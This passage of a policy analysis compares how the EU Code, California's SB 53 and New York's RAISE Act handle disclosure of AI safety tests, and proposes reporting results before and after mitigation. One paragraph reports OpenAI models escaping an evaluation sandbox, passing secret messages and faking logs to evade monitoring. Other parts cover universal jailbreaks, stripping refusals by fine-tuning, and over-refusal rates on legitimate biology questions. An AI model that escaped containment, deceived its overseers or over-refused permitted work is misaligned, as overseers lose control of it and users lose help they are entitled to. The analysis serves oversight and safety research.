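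Earlier drafts would have required signatories to publish more. In the European Commission's second draft, they had to publish at least their Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions, or similar documents such as system cards. A proposed indicator gave them five days after release to do so. The drafters had already softened this commitment because providers complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act.

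The European Commission's third draft required publication only where necessary. The drafters wanted to align the Code with the Act, although they acknowledged that companies already commonly published such documents. Their legal point is fair, since the Act does not make safety test results public. But it does not explain why the final text doesn't expressly require test methods or the reasons for release, which the documents described in the third draft would still have covered.

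Outsiders may learn more from independent evaluators, whom signatories must give free access after release. Under Measure 3.5, evaluators get access to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations. An evaluator with both versions could measure the effect of the mitigations and publish it. The provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against an evaluator who follows certain rules. But the provider selects the evaluators, and the chapter requires only an "adequate number" of them.

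### Similar models and small firms

Some of these duties do not apply if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2, a model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and the provider must know of no other difference, such as weaker mitigations, that could materially raise the risk.

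The reference can be a model that went through the full process and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. It can also be a model that reached the market before 10 July 2025, if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. In that case, the AI Office may have no Model Report for it.

If a model qualifies for every risk, its provider need not arrange outside evaluations, publish a summary or update the Model Report every six months. The provider must still write a Model Report that justifies the exemption. The exemption is sensible for a smaller version of a model that the AI Office already knows well, but the comparison of mitigations is its weak point. Capability benchmarks will not show that the new model's filter fails more often, and the appendix refers only to "known" differences, so a provider that tested the filter poorly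 might not know about the higher failure rate.

Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger companies, may give less detail in the Model Report if their size and capacity make this necessary. The third draft listed what small firms could omit, including the findings of open-ended adversarial testing. The final text replaces the list with a general permission, which is more flexible but harder to check. Firms that use it can report less, but must still meet the testing requirements in Appendix 3. Small firms can ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations.

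### Objections and replies

Besides objecting to publication, providers worried that sending Model Reports to the AI Office would look like asking for approval. The drafters replied in the second draft that the report was due at release, not before, but encouraged providers to send it two weeks early. They dropped this encouragement from the final text.

Some respondents also opposed a requirement in the first draft that the Model Report match the documents a company had used for its internal decision. They argued that lawyers might then insist on approving research into risks before it began. The drafters removed the requirement and asked for the reasons behind the decision instead. The concern was plausible, but without the requirement, a report written for a regulator can make a better case for release than the one executives saw.

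Some stakeholders had read the second draft as requiring a six-month update, but the third draft clarified that only material changes would trigger an update. The final text restored the six-month rule for a provider's most capable models.

Critics also said there were too few qualified outside evaluators. The third draft gave providers until November 2025 to find them. The final text has no grace period, but a provider may go ahead without an outside evaluator if it fails to find one, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

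Civil society organisations and some small firms wanted the Code to refer to the EU's whistleblowing directive. Whistleblowing matters for documentation because employees may be the only people who know that a Model Report omits a bad result. The drafters moved the reference to a recital, and the third draft committed signatories not to retaliate against staff who informed the authorities about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is only one example of a "healthy risk culture".

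In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but wrote that it had required difficult trade-offs. They recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel and expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

The open letter described by Uuk calls for more staff at the AI Office, and this would also help the office to verify providers' claims. The Model Report gives the AI Office far more to check than Annex XI does, but the provider still runs most of the tests and decides which results are relevant.

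### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) puts the number higher, at about 26. Many signatories probably don't have to write a Model Report, since the drafters assumed that the Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

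Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to do so. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either.

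Bertuzzi reported that companies that sign the Code could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. According to the European Commission, companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model still has to evaluate it and mitigate its risks, but it has not committed to sending a Model Report. The AI Office would have to ask it for random samples or a comparison with the fully elicited model.

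## California and New York: public summaries at release

California requires large developers to publish at least summaries of their safety assessments whenever they release a frontier model. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York will apply a close copy from 1 January 2027. The main document is public in both states, and neither state receives anything like the EU's confidential Model Report.

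### Which developers and which risks

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

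A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk across its models, and must comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

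The last condition could keep some test results out of the public report. In the earlier example, a model completed 60 of 100 cyberattack tasks with mitigations off and 5 with them on. If the danger is that a human hacker will direct such a model step by step, the attack appears to fall outside the definition because a human is supervising it. The developer could then argue that it need not summarise the test. The EU Code covers large-scale cyberattacks without this condition, as well as harmful manipulation, which California's definition omits.

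### What the word "summaries" leaves open

Section 22757.12(c) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as deployment, whereas the EU Code allows them to deliver the Model Report some weeks late. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework.

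The Act does not define "summary". Before the vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The developer therefore decides whether to name its tests, identify the version it tested or describe its elicitation. It also decides what counts as a result, which could be a score, such as "the model completed 5 of 100 tasks", or a conclusion, such as "the risk remained below our threshold".

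The developer in the example could report that it had assessed the risk of autonomous cyberattacks and found it below its threshold with mitigations in place. It could add that an outside firm had run some of the tests and that its safety committee had approved the release. This summary would touch on all four items without giving the figures of 60 or 5.

The Attorney General could argue that such a report is too thin. The Act lists results separately from assessments and instructs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". In the developer's favor, another clause encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, which implies that a report can fall short of that standard and still comply.

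No clause explicitly requires developers to report the effect of a mitigation. The closest provisions require the framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment and how it uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. A developer can satisfy both by describing a procedure, without giving a figure for any model.

The transparency report could still cover a mitigation's effect under the words "other steps taken". Only a developer that commits in its framework to running the same test with and without mitigations must do so and summarise that step for each new model. Each added commitment is another that the developer can be penalised for breaking, so a cautious developer has a reason to keep its framework vague. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

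*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the Act, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government the power to verify their claims.

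California's Act relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It gives no agency a right to test a model or to demand the records behind a summary. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the Act covers. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly committee, legislators dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

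### Redactions, false statements and confidential filings

A developer can meet the reporting duty by including the required information in a system card. This avoids a second document but mixes compulsory and voluntary disclosures, so a reader of a 200-page card cannot easily tell which parts the developer could legally leave out next time.

The Act permits redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule is more useful for a detailed document, where readers can at least see that something is missing, than for a summary. A developer that leaves a figure out of its summary has arguably redacted nothing, so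 it would not have to explain the omission, and the five-year rule would not require it to keep the test results.

The ban on false statements partly fills this gap. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. If the developer in the example wrote that its model was unable to attack networks, despite a test result of 60, it would probably violate the ban. The statement "with mitigations active, the model completed 5 of 100 tasks" is harder to challenge because it is true, even though many readers would wrongly conclude from it that the model lacks the ability.

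The ban does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects an honest developer that reported too low a score because its testers failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. It may also protect a developer that never tested the model without mitigations, and so had no higher score to conceal, unless the Attorney General can show that relying on such limited testing was unreasonable.

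Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the cap is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% of turnover under the EU AI Act. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the California Act sets no fine for a smaller one that publishes a false statement.

The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to third parties, but a model can pose risks earlier, while the company uses it only internally, for example by getting around the company's own monitoring. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office accepts the summaries confidentially through its page *California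 Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

Employees are the Act's best check on whether a summary is accurate, because they may know of a test result that the published report omits. If staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the Act, the developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General. The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

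### New York's copy and its rule-making power

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the act's text with California's wording.

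The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 almost word for word in its clauses on the transparency report, redactions and false statements. It therefore defines "summaries" no more exactly than California does, and these clauses also leave out the effects of mitigations. Another law firm's comparison, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, calls the required frameworks identical too, but they differ slightly. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a Californian one must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A regulator could use New York's wording to reject a framework that mentions tests of mitigations without explaining them.

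The main differences are in oversight:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services, mainly for incident reports and internal-use summaries | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Rule-making | No general power | Broad power, including over reporting and publication |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or one the developer specifies | Every three months, or one the office agrees to |
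| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

The rule-making power could matter most for test results. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* allows the new office to adopt rules to implement the Act and says it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Its examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, but the office is not limited to these. The office could, for instance, propose that a summary of results identify the version tested and give the scores with and without mitigations.

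Morrison Foerster reads New York's "Rulemaking authority" section as allowing the office to impose new requirements, and the title makes that the more natural reading. A developer might argue that "consider" is weaker than "impose", or that a table of scores is no longer a summary. California would need new legislation to impose new requirements.

In exchange, New York dropped two requirements from its original bill. That bill would have required large companies to undergo third-party audits and barred them from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The amended Act requires a developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can say so.

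Under the earlier version in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a developer had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, and send a redacted copy to the Attorney General. Under the amended Act, it must keep redacted information for five years, and must send its framework to the state only if the new office makes a rule requiring it.

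Illinois has since passed a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest standard these states have in common, so a New York reporting rule could change what companies publish everywhere.

### Complaints and investigations so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra mitigations at that level, to prevent the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI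 called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said it had clarified in the model's system card that the extra mitigations were necessary only if a model could also act independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when it released the model and reported that it had complied. Its evidence on autonomy was also hard to check. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxy evaluations and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

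The second test of the law came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in began in a cybersecurity evaluation for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

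Most of the Act's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category requires no such harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, the models left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED attributes the exemption partly to the models being under evaluation. But the Act excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The legal research group LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the state laws.

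The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators at METR and Redwood Research whom the company had invited. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how effective its mitigations related to the incident had been. The best-documented containment failure at a frontier developer therefore led to no independent finding on the effectiveness of those mitigations, and SB 53 did not require one.

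Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI has called for a stronger law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, argues that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

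The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since opened a formal investigation into the incident. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that Bonta wants more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. A subpoena can require a developer to produce records that SB 53 lets it summarise, but the state has to open an investigation first, and in this case it did so only after another company had been hacked.

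### The federal level

Both states dropped outside auditors from their bills, but a voluntary federal agreement now includes them. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. An audit of controls can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but the auditor would have to examine or repeat those tests to establish whether the company's mitigations work.

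Three proposals in Congress would give the government evidence of its own. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much a developer would have to prove, and when:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not fix a level of performance that a developer's test results must show.
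- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A developer would need to satisfy the regulator in advance, whereas under SB 53 it can publish its summary on release day.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see tests as they happen and would depend less on the developer's account, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

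None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but it would also make independent third-party assessment compulsory, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Davis Wright Tremaine considers both state laws prime targets for a challenge under an executive order that directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

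## The proposal to report results before and after mitigation

In March 2025, Bowen and three colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed that providers test each model before and after mitigation and report both results, because either one alone can mislead. Neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws plainly require this comparison.

A pre-mitigation result estimates the harm someone could do with unrestricted access to the model. Attackers can get close to such access by using prompts that bypass the model's refusals, misusing a fine-tuning service, or stealing the weights. But a pre-mitigation result does not show how well the mitigations work when the model stays on the provider's servers.

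A post-mitigation result estimates what people can get from the released product. Testers cannot try every attack, so the result is only a lower bound on the possible harm.

Combining the two results gives four cases:

| Dangerous abilities before mitigation | Refusal after mitigation | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably fit for release, even with open weights |
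| None found | Weak | May be fit for release, but the provider needs stronger mitigations before it releases a more capable model |
| Found | Strong | May be fit for restricted release on the provider's servers; the weights must stay secret |
| Found | Weak | Unfit for any release until the provider strengthens the mitigations |

A provider that finds no dangerous abilities in a model may stop testing there. It would then not learn that its refusal training works badly until a later model has such abilities and the refusals matter.

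### What companies disclosed in early 2025

Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what companies had published by then and found that few had reported results from both before and after mitigation. OpenAI came closest with its system card for o1, which gave figures for both versions of the model on chemical and biological tests and described the methods.

Anthropic and Google had each published only half of the before-and-after comparison. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models and disclosed whether the results crossed certain thresholds. It did not specify how often this version still refused, and it published no post-mitigation results. Google tested only the post-mitigation version of Gemini 1.5 and wrote that refusals had become more frequent, without giving a rate. The missing pre-mitigation result mattered more than the post-mitigation one because Google's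 cloud customers could at the time train Gemini 1.5 further on any data they liked, which made it easy to remove the refusals.

Other companies disclosed less. Meta wrote a single sentence about chemical, biological and similar risks from Llama 3.1, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users but did not identify the version tested. Alibaba's card for Qwen-2 reported a brief test of whether the model complied with requests about subjects such as fraud, and DeepSeek's card for V3 reported no safety evaluation.

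These models are several generations old, so the details of the survey are out of date. The survey still shows that a reader cannot interpret "low-refusal" or "without guardrails" unless the provider defines the term.

### Tests on four models

To show how results from before and after mitigation can be used together, Bowen and colleagues tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated the models' abilities using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark. The questions cover knowledge that could contribute to dangerous work but are harmless enough that the released models almost never refused them.

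For the second test, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning a chemical attack might ask. They kept only the 39 requests that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied with them.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
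| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Suppose a regulator considers accuracy above 60% too dangerous. GPT-4o then has dangerous abilities and weak refusal, so OpenAI should strengthen its mitigations before any release. o1 has similar abilities but usually refuses, so OpenAI could offer it on its own servers and focus on protecting the weights. If the limit is 80%, all four models might be fit for release, but GPT-4o's high compliance would still be a reason for concern about OpenAI's next model.

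The figures are too imprecise to support much more than this illustration. The test had only 39 requests, so a model that complied with five (13%) has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 27%. The test can distinguish GPT-4o from the other three models but cannot rank those three. Claude's 55% is also uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so it could be as high as the 60% limit. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Claude and Gemini might be safe even with open weights. One chemistry benchmark cannot establish that, and they caution that their findings are not definitive safety assessments.

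The two columns also don't show the effect of mitigation, because they come from different tests. The researchers came closer to measuring that effect with Meta's openly available Llama 3 models, which they trained to stop refusing and then compared with the originals. In the 8-billion-parameter version, refusals of the dangerous requests fell from 80% to 8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed (54% before the training, 52% after). In a 70-billion-parameter version, refusals fell from 46% to 8% and accuracy stayed at 64%.

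But the smaller model's accuracy on the dangerous requests went from 18% to 15% once it had stopped refusing, and the larger model's stayed at 15%. Bowen and colleagues have limited confidence in these scores because the automated grader makes mistakes. Even so, a provider cannot assume that a large fall in refusals means an equally large gain in what an attacker can do, so it has to measure completed tasks as well as refusals.

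### What providers would report, and to whom

Bowen and colleagues want every provider to report the results of three kinds of test: the model's dangerous abilities before mitigation, its refusals after mitigation, and how well the mitigations withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. The government bodies that receive the full results would write public summaries, which providers would include in their model cards. Government agencies would also have a right to test the models themselves, including the pre-mitigation versions.

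At a minimum, the public would learn whether a model had crossed particular capability thresholds, without seeing exact scores. People would then know whether a model has a dangerous ability, but not how much the mitigations reduce it. To learn that, they would depend on the government's summary, and Bowen and colleagues do not specify what it must contain.

A provider might object that it needs only one of the two results. Engineers often justify a system with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for a given use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In an "inability" case, the provider argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, while in a "control" case it relies on mitigations. If either argument succeeds, the provider could stop testing.

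Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also inform planning for future models and for mitigation failures. This is a modest reason to require thorough testing of a harmless model's refusals, and a lighter test would probably be enough. The reply is much stronger for a model with dangerous abilities, because the provider needs the pre-mitigation result to work out how much its mitigations must achieve. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues present a control case for an imaginary provider, starting their calculation from the risk the model poses before mitigation.

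### Calculating a mitigation effect

In the earlier cyberattack example, the mitigation effect was a drop of 55 tasks. Dividing the drop by the pre-mitigation result turns it into a proportion, which makes tests of different sizes easier to compare:

E(a) = 1 − P(a) / P₀

Here P₀ is the share of tasks that the version without mitigations completes. P(a) is the share that the released version completes when attackers apply effort a, and E(a) is the proportion of the original capability that the mitigations remove at that effort.

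Take an invented example, in which a provider tests its model on 200 harmful tasks:

| Version and condition | Tasks completed | Share | Mitigation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version, plain requests | 120 | 60% | |
| Released version, plain requests | 4 | 2% | 97% |
| Released version, five skilled testers with 40 hours each | 50 | 25% | 58% |

For plain requests, the effect is 1 − 2/60, or about 97%. Under adversarial effort, it is 1 − 25/60, or about 58%. Both figures are correct, but a provider that published only the first, without saying that it applies to plain requests, would give readers a poor idea of what a determined attacker could do.

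The proportion can also mislead if reported without the underlying scores. Mitigations that cut a model's success rate from 2% to 1% have an effect of 50%, close to the 58% in the example, but the danger is very different. A provider should therefore report all three shares and the number of tasks.

The 25% is an estimate, since another 200 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different result. Its standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 31%. If the 60% is treated as exact, the mitigation effect lies between about 48% and 68%.

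This calculation assumes 200 independent tasks. Repeating a task shows how reliably the model completes it but adds little information about other tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute therefore calculates a success rate for each task, usually from ten attempts, and the error from the differences between tasks. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would also give the provider in the example 200 attempts, but the interval could be as wide as 6% to 44%.

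The interval does not cover errors in how the provider ran the test, which can make the measured effect too small or too large. If the testers elicited the helpful-only version poorly, its true score might be 80%, and the mitigations would be removing 69% of the capability instead of 58%. If the attackers were unskilled, the mitigated version's true score under attack might be 40%, and the mitigations would be removing only 33%. A provider that wants its mitigations to look good has an incentive to elicit the helpful-only version well and attack the mitigated version badly, so readers need to know how much work went into each.

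### The cost to legitimate users

A filter that blocked every request would have a mitigation effect of 100% but make the model useless. The provider therefore also needs to compare how often the two versions refuse harmless requests from the same fields. Suppose, in the invented example, that the helpful-only version refuses 5 of 500 such requests (1%) and the released version refuses 35 (7%). The mitigations have then raised the rate of wrongful refusals by six percentage points.

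Real refusal rates can be much higher. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), Mahato put legitimate biology questions to several released models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. A model with no mitigations would also refuse none, so these figures do not establish that Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini have better mitigations.

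Mahato compared pairs of questions on the same topic, one benign and one with possible harmful uses, to separate selective refusal from refusal in general. Opus refused the riskier questions 55.3 percentage points more often. A provider that reported this difference beside the rate of wrongful refusals would show customers how well its mitigations distinguish risky requests from benign ones and how often they block legitimate requests.

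### Measuring the attacker's effort

The 58% in the invented example applies to one amount of effort, and a tester with more time might do better. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose replacing the single percentage with a curve for each tester that shows how many harmful requests the tester gets answered over time. An automated or human grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's.

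They then convert the extra hours into an estimate of risk. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and can use Q of them a day. Without mitigations, this takes r/Q days. If getting past the mitigations takes another E(r) days, their model assumes that

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the attacker's chances of success after a given time, without and with mitigations. (E here stands for time, not for the mitigation effect.) For example, an attacker who needs 100 answers and uses 10 a day would finish in 10 days. If the mitigations cost another 30 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 40.

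The expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. If most would give up within a month, a delay until day 40 prevents most of the harm even though the mitigations never stop a patient attacker. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, many of which come from expert judgement. A reader should trust the measured hours more than the final estimate of harm.

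The hours experts need to find an attack show differences between systems that a success rate would hide. The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it has tested. These attacks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without mitigations, so once one succeeds, the mitigation effect is close to zero. But the effort needed varies greatly. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, experts took 10 minutes to find an attack on the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours on the second's.

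FAR.AI now measures effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find an attack that succeeded on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding an attack that worked in every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed for under $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

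A common test like this makes companies easier to compare, since they usually measure their mitigations against those of their own previous model. But the prices apply to a low-effort attacker, and an expert could find many more attacks. The prices also measure only how strong the mitigations are, so readers still need pre-mitigation results to know what an attacker would gain for the money.

### When no version without mitigations exists

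A provider that trains for safety throughout a model's development has to build a helpful-only version for the comparison. The Llama experiment by Bowen and colleagues suggests that removing refusals can leave a model's knowledge mostly intact. However, the experiment used models that are small by today's standards, and o1's lower pre-mitigation scores on two tests are evidence against this.

A helpful-only version still has any mitigations built into its training data, such as the removal of dangerous biology papers, so the provider should name these when it reports the effect of its other mitigations. An outside tester can instead compare the model with a similar one that has no mitigations, as the AI Security Institute did, but some of the measured effect may then come from other differences between the two models.

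With open-weight models, outsiders can make the comparison without the provider's help. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) did so for two families, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, and found that the gap between versions with and without mitigations grew with model size. Its measure multiplies the share of dangerous questions a model answers by its accuracy on comparable harmless ones. A model that answers 90% of the dangerous questions and gets 60% of the harmless ones right scores 54%. This method avoids publishing dangerous test material, but it overstates the danger if the model is worse at the dangerous questions than the harmless ones.

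Building a helpful-only version is also risky, because someone could steal or misuse it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version to plan a cyberattack. They suggest controls that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and limits on what each person can see.

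An evaluator can make a basic comparison without access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a provider can let outsiders send questions to a helpful-only version, with filters off, through an interface the provider controls. Lack of time may be a greater constraint than lack of access. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is little time to test two versions and attack one of them thoroughly.

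### Mitigations that overlap

Most providers combine several mitigations, and it is tempting to test each one and calculate the total. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. But an attack that fools one filter may be more likely to fool the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the share that gets past both:

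p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each filter misses and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With a correlation of 0.5, the two filters together miss 5.5% of attacks, more than five times the first estimate.

The formula applies only if both filters receive the same input. In a real system, one layer may change what the next one receives, and attackers adapt to the whole combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers around two small, older open models. Estimates based on individual layers understated how often attacks succeeded in every comparison precise enough to judge. The combined system was also estimated to refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the measured rate was 83%.

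A layer's strength also depended on the kind of attack. One classifier cut the success rate of the first kind from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of a second kind that used a thirtieth of the search budget. Results will differ for current commercial systems, but the experiment is a good reason to test the assembled system and to name the kinds of attack used.

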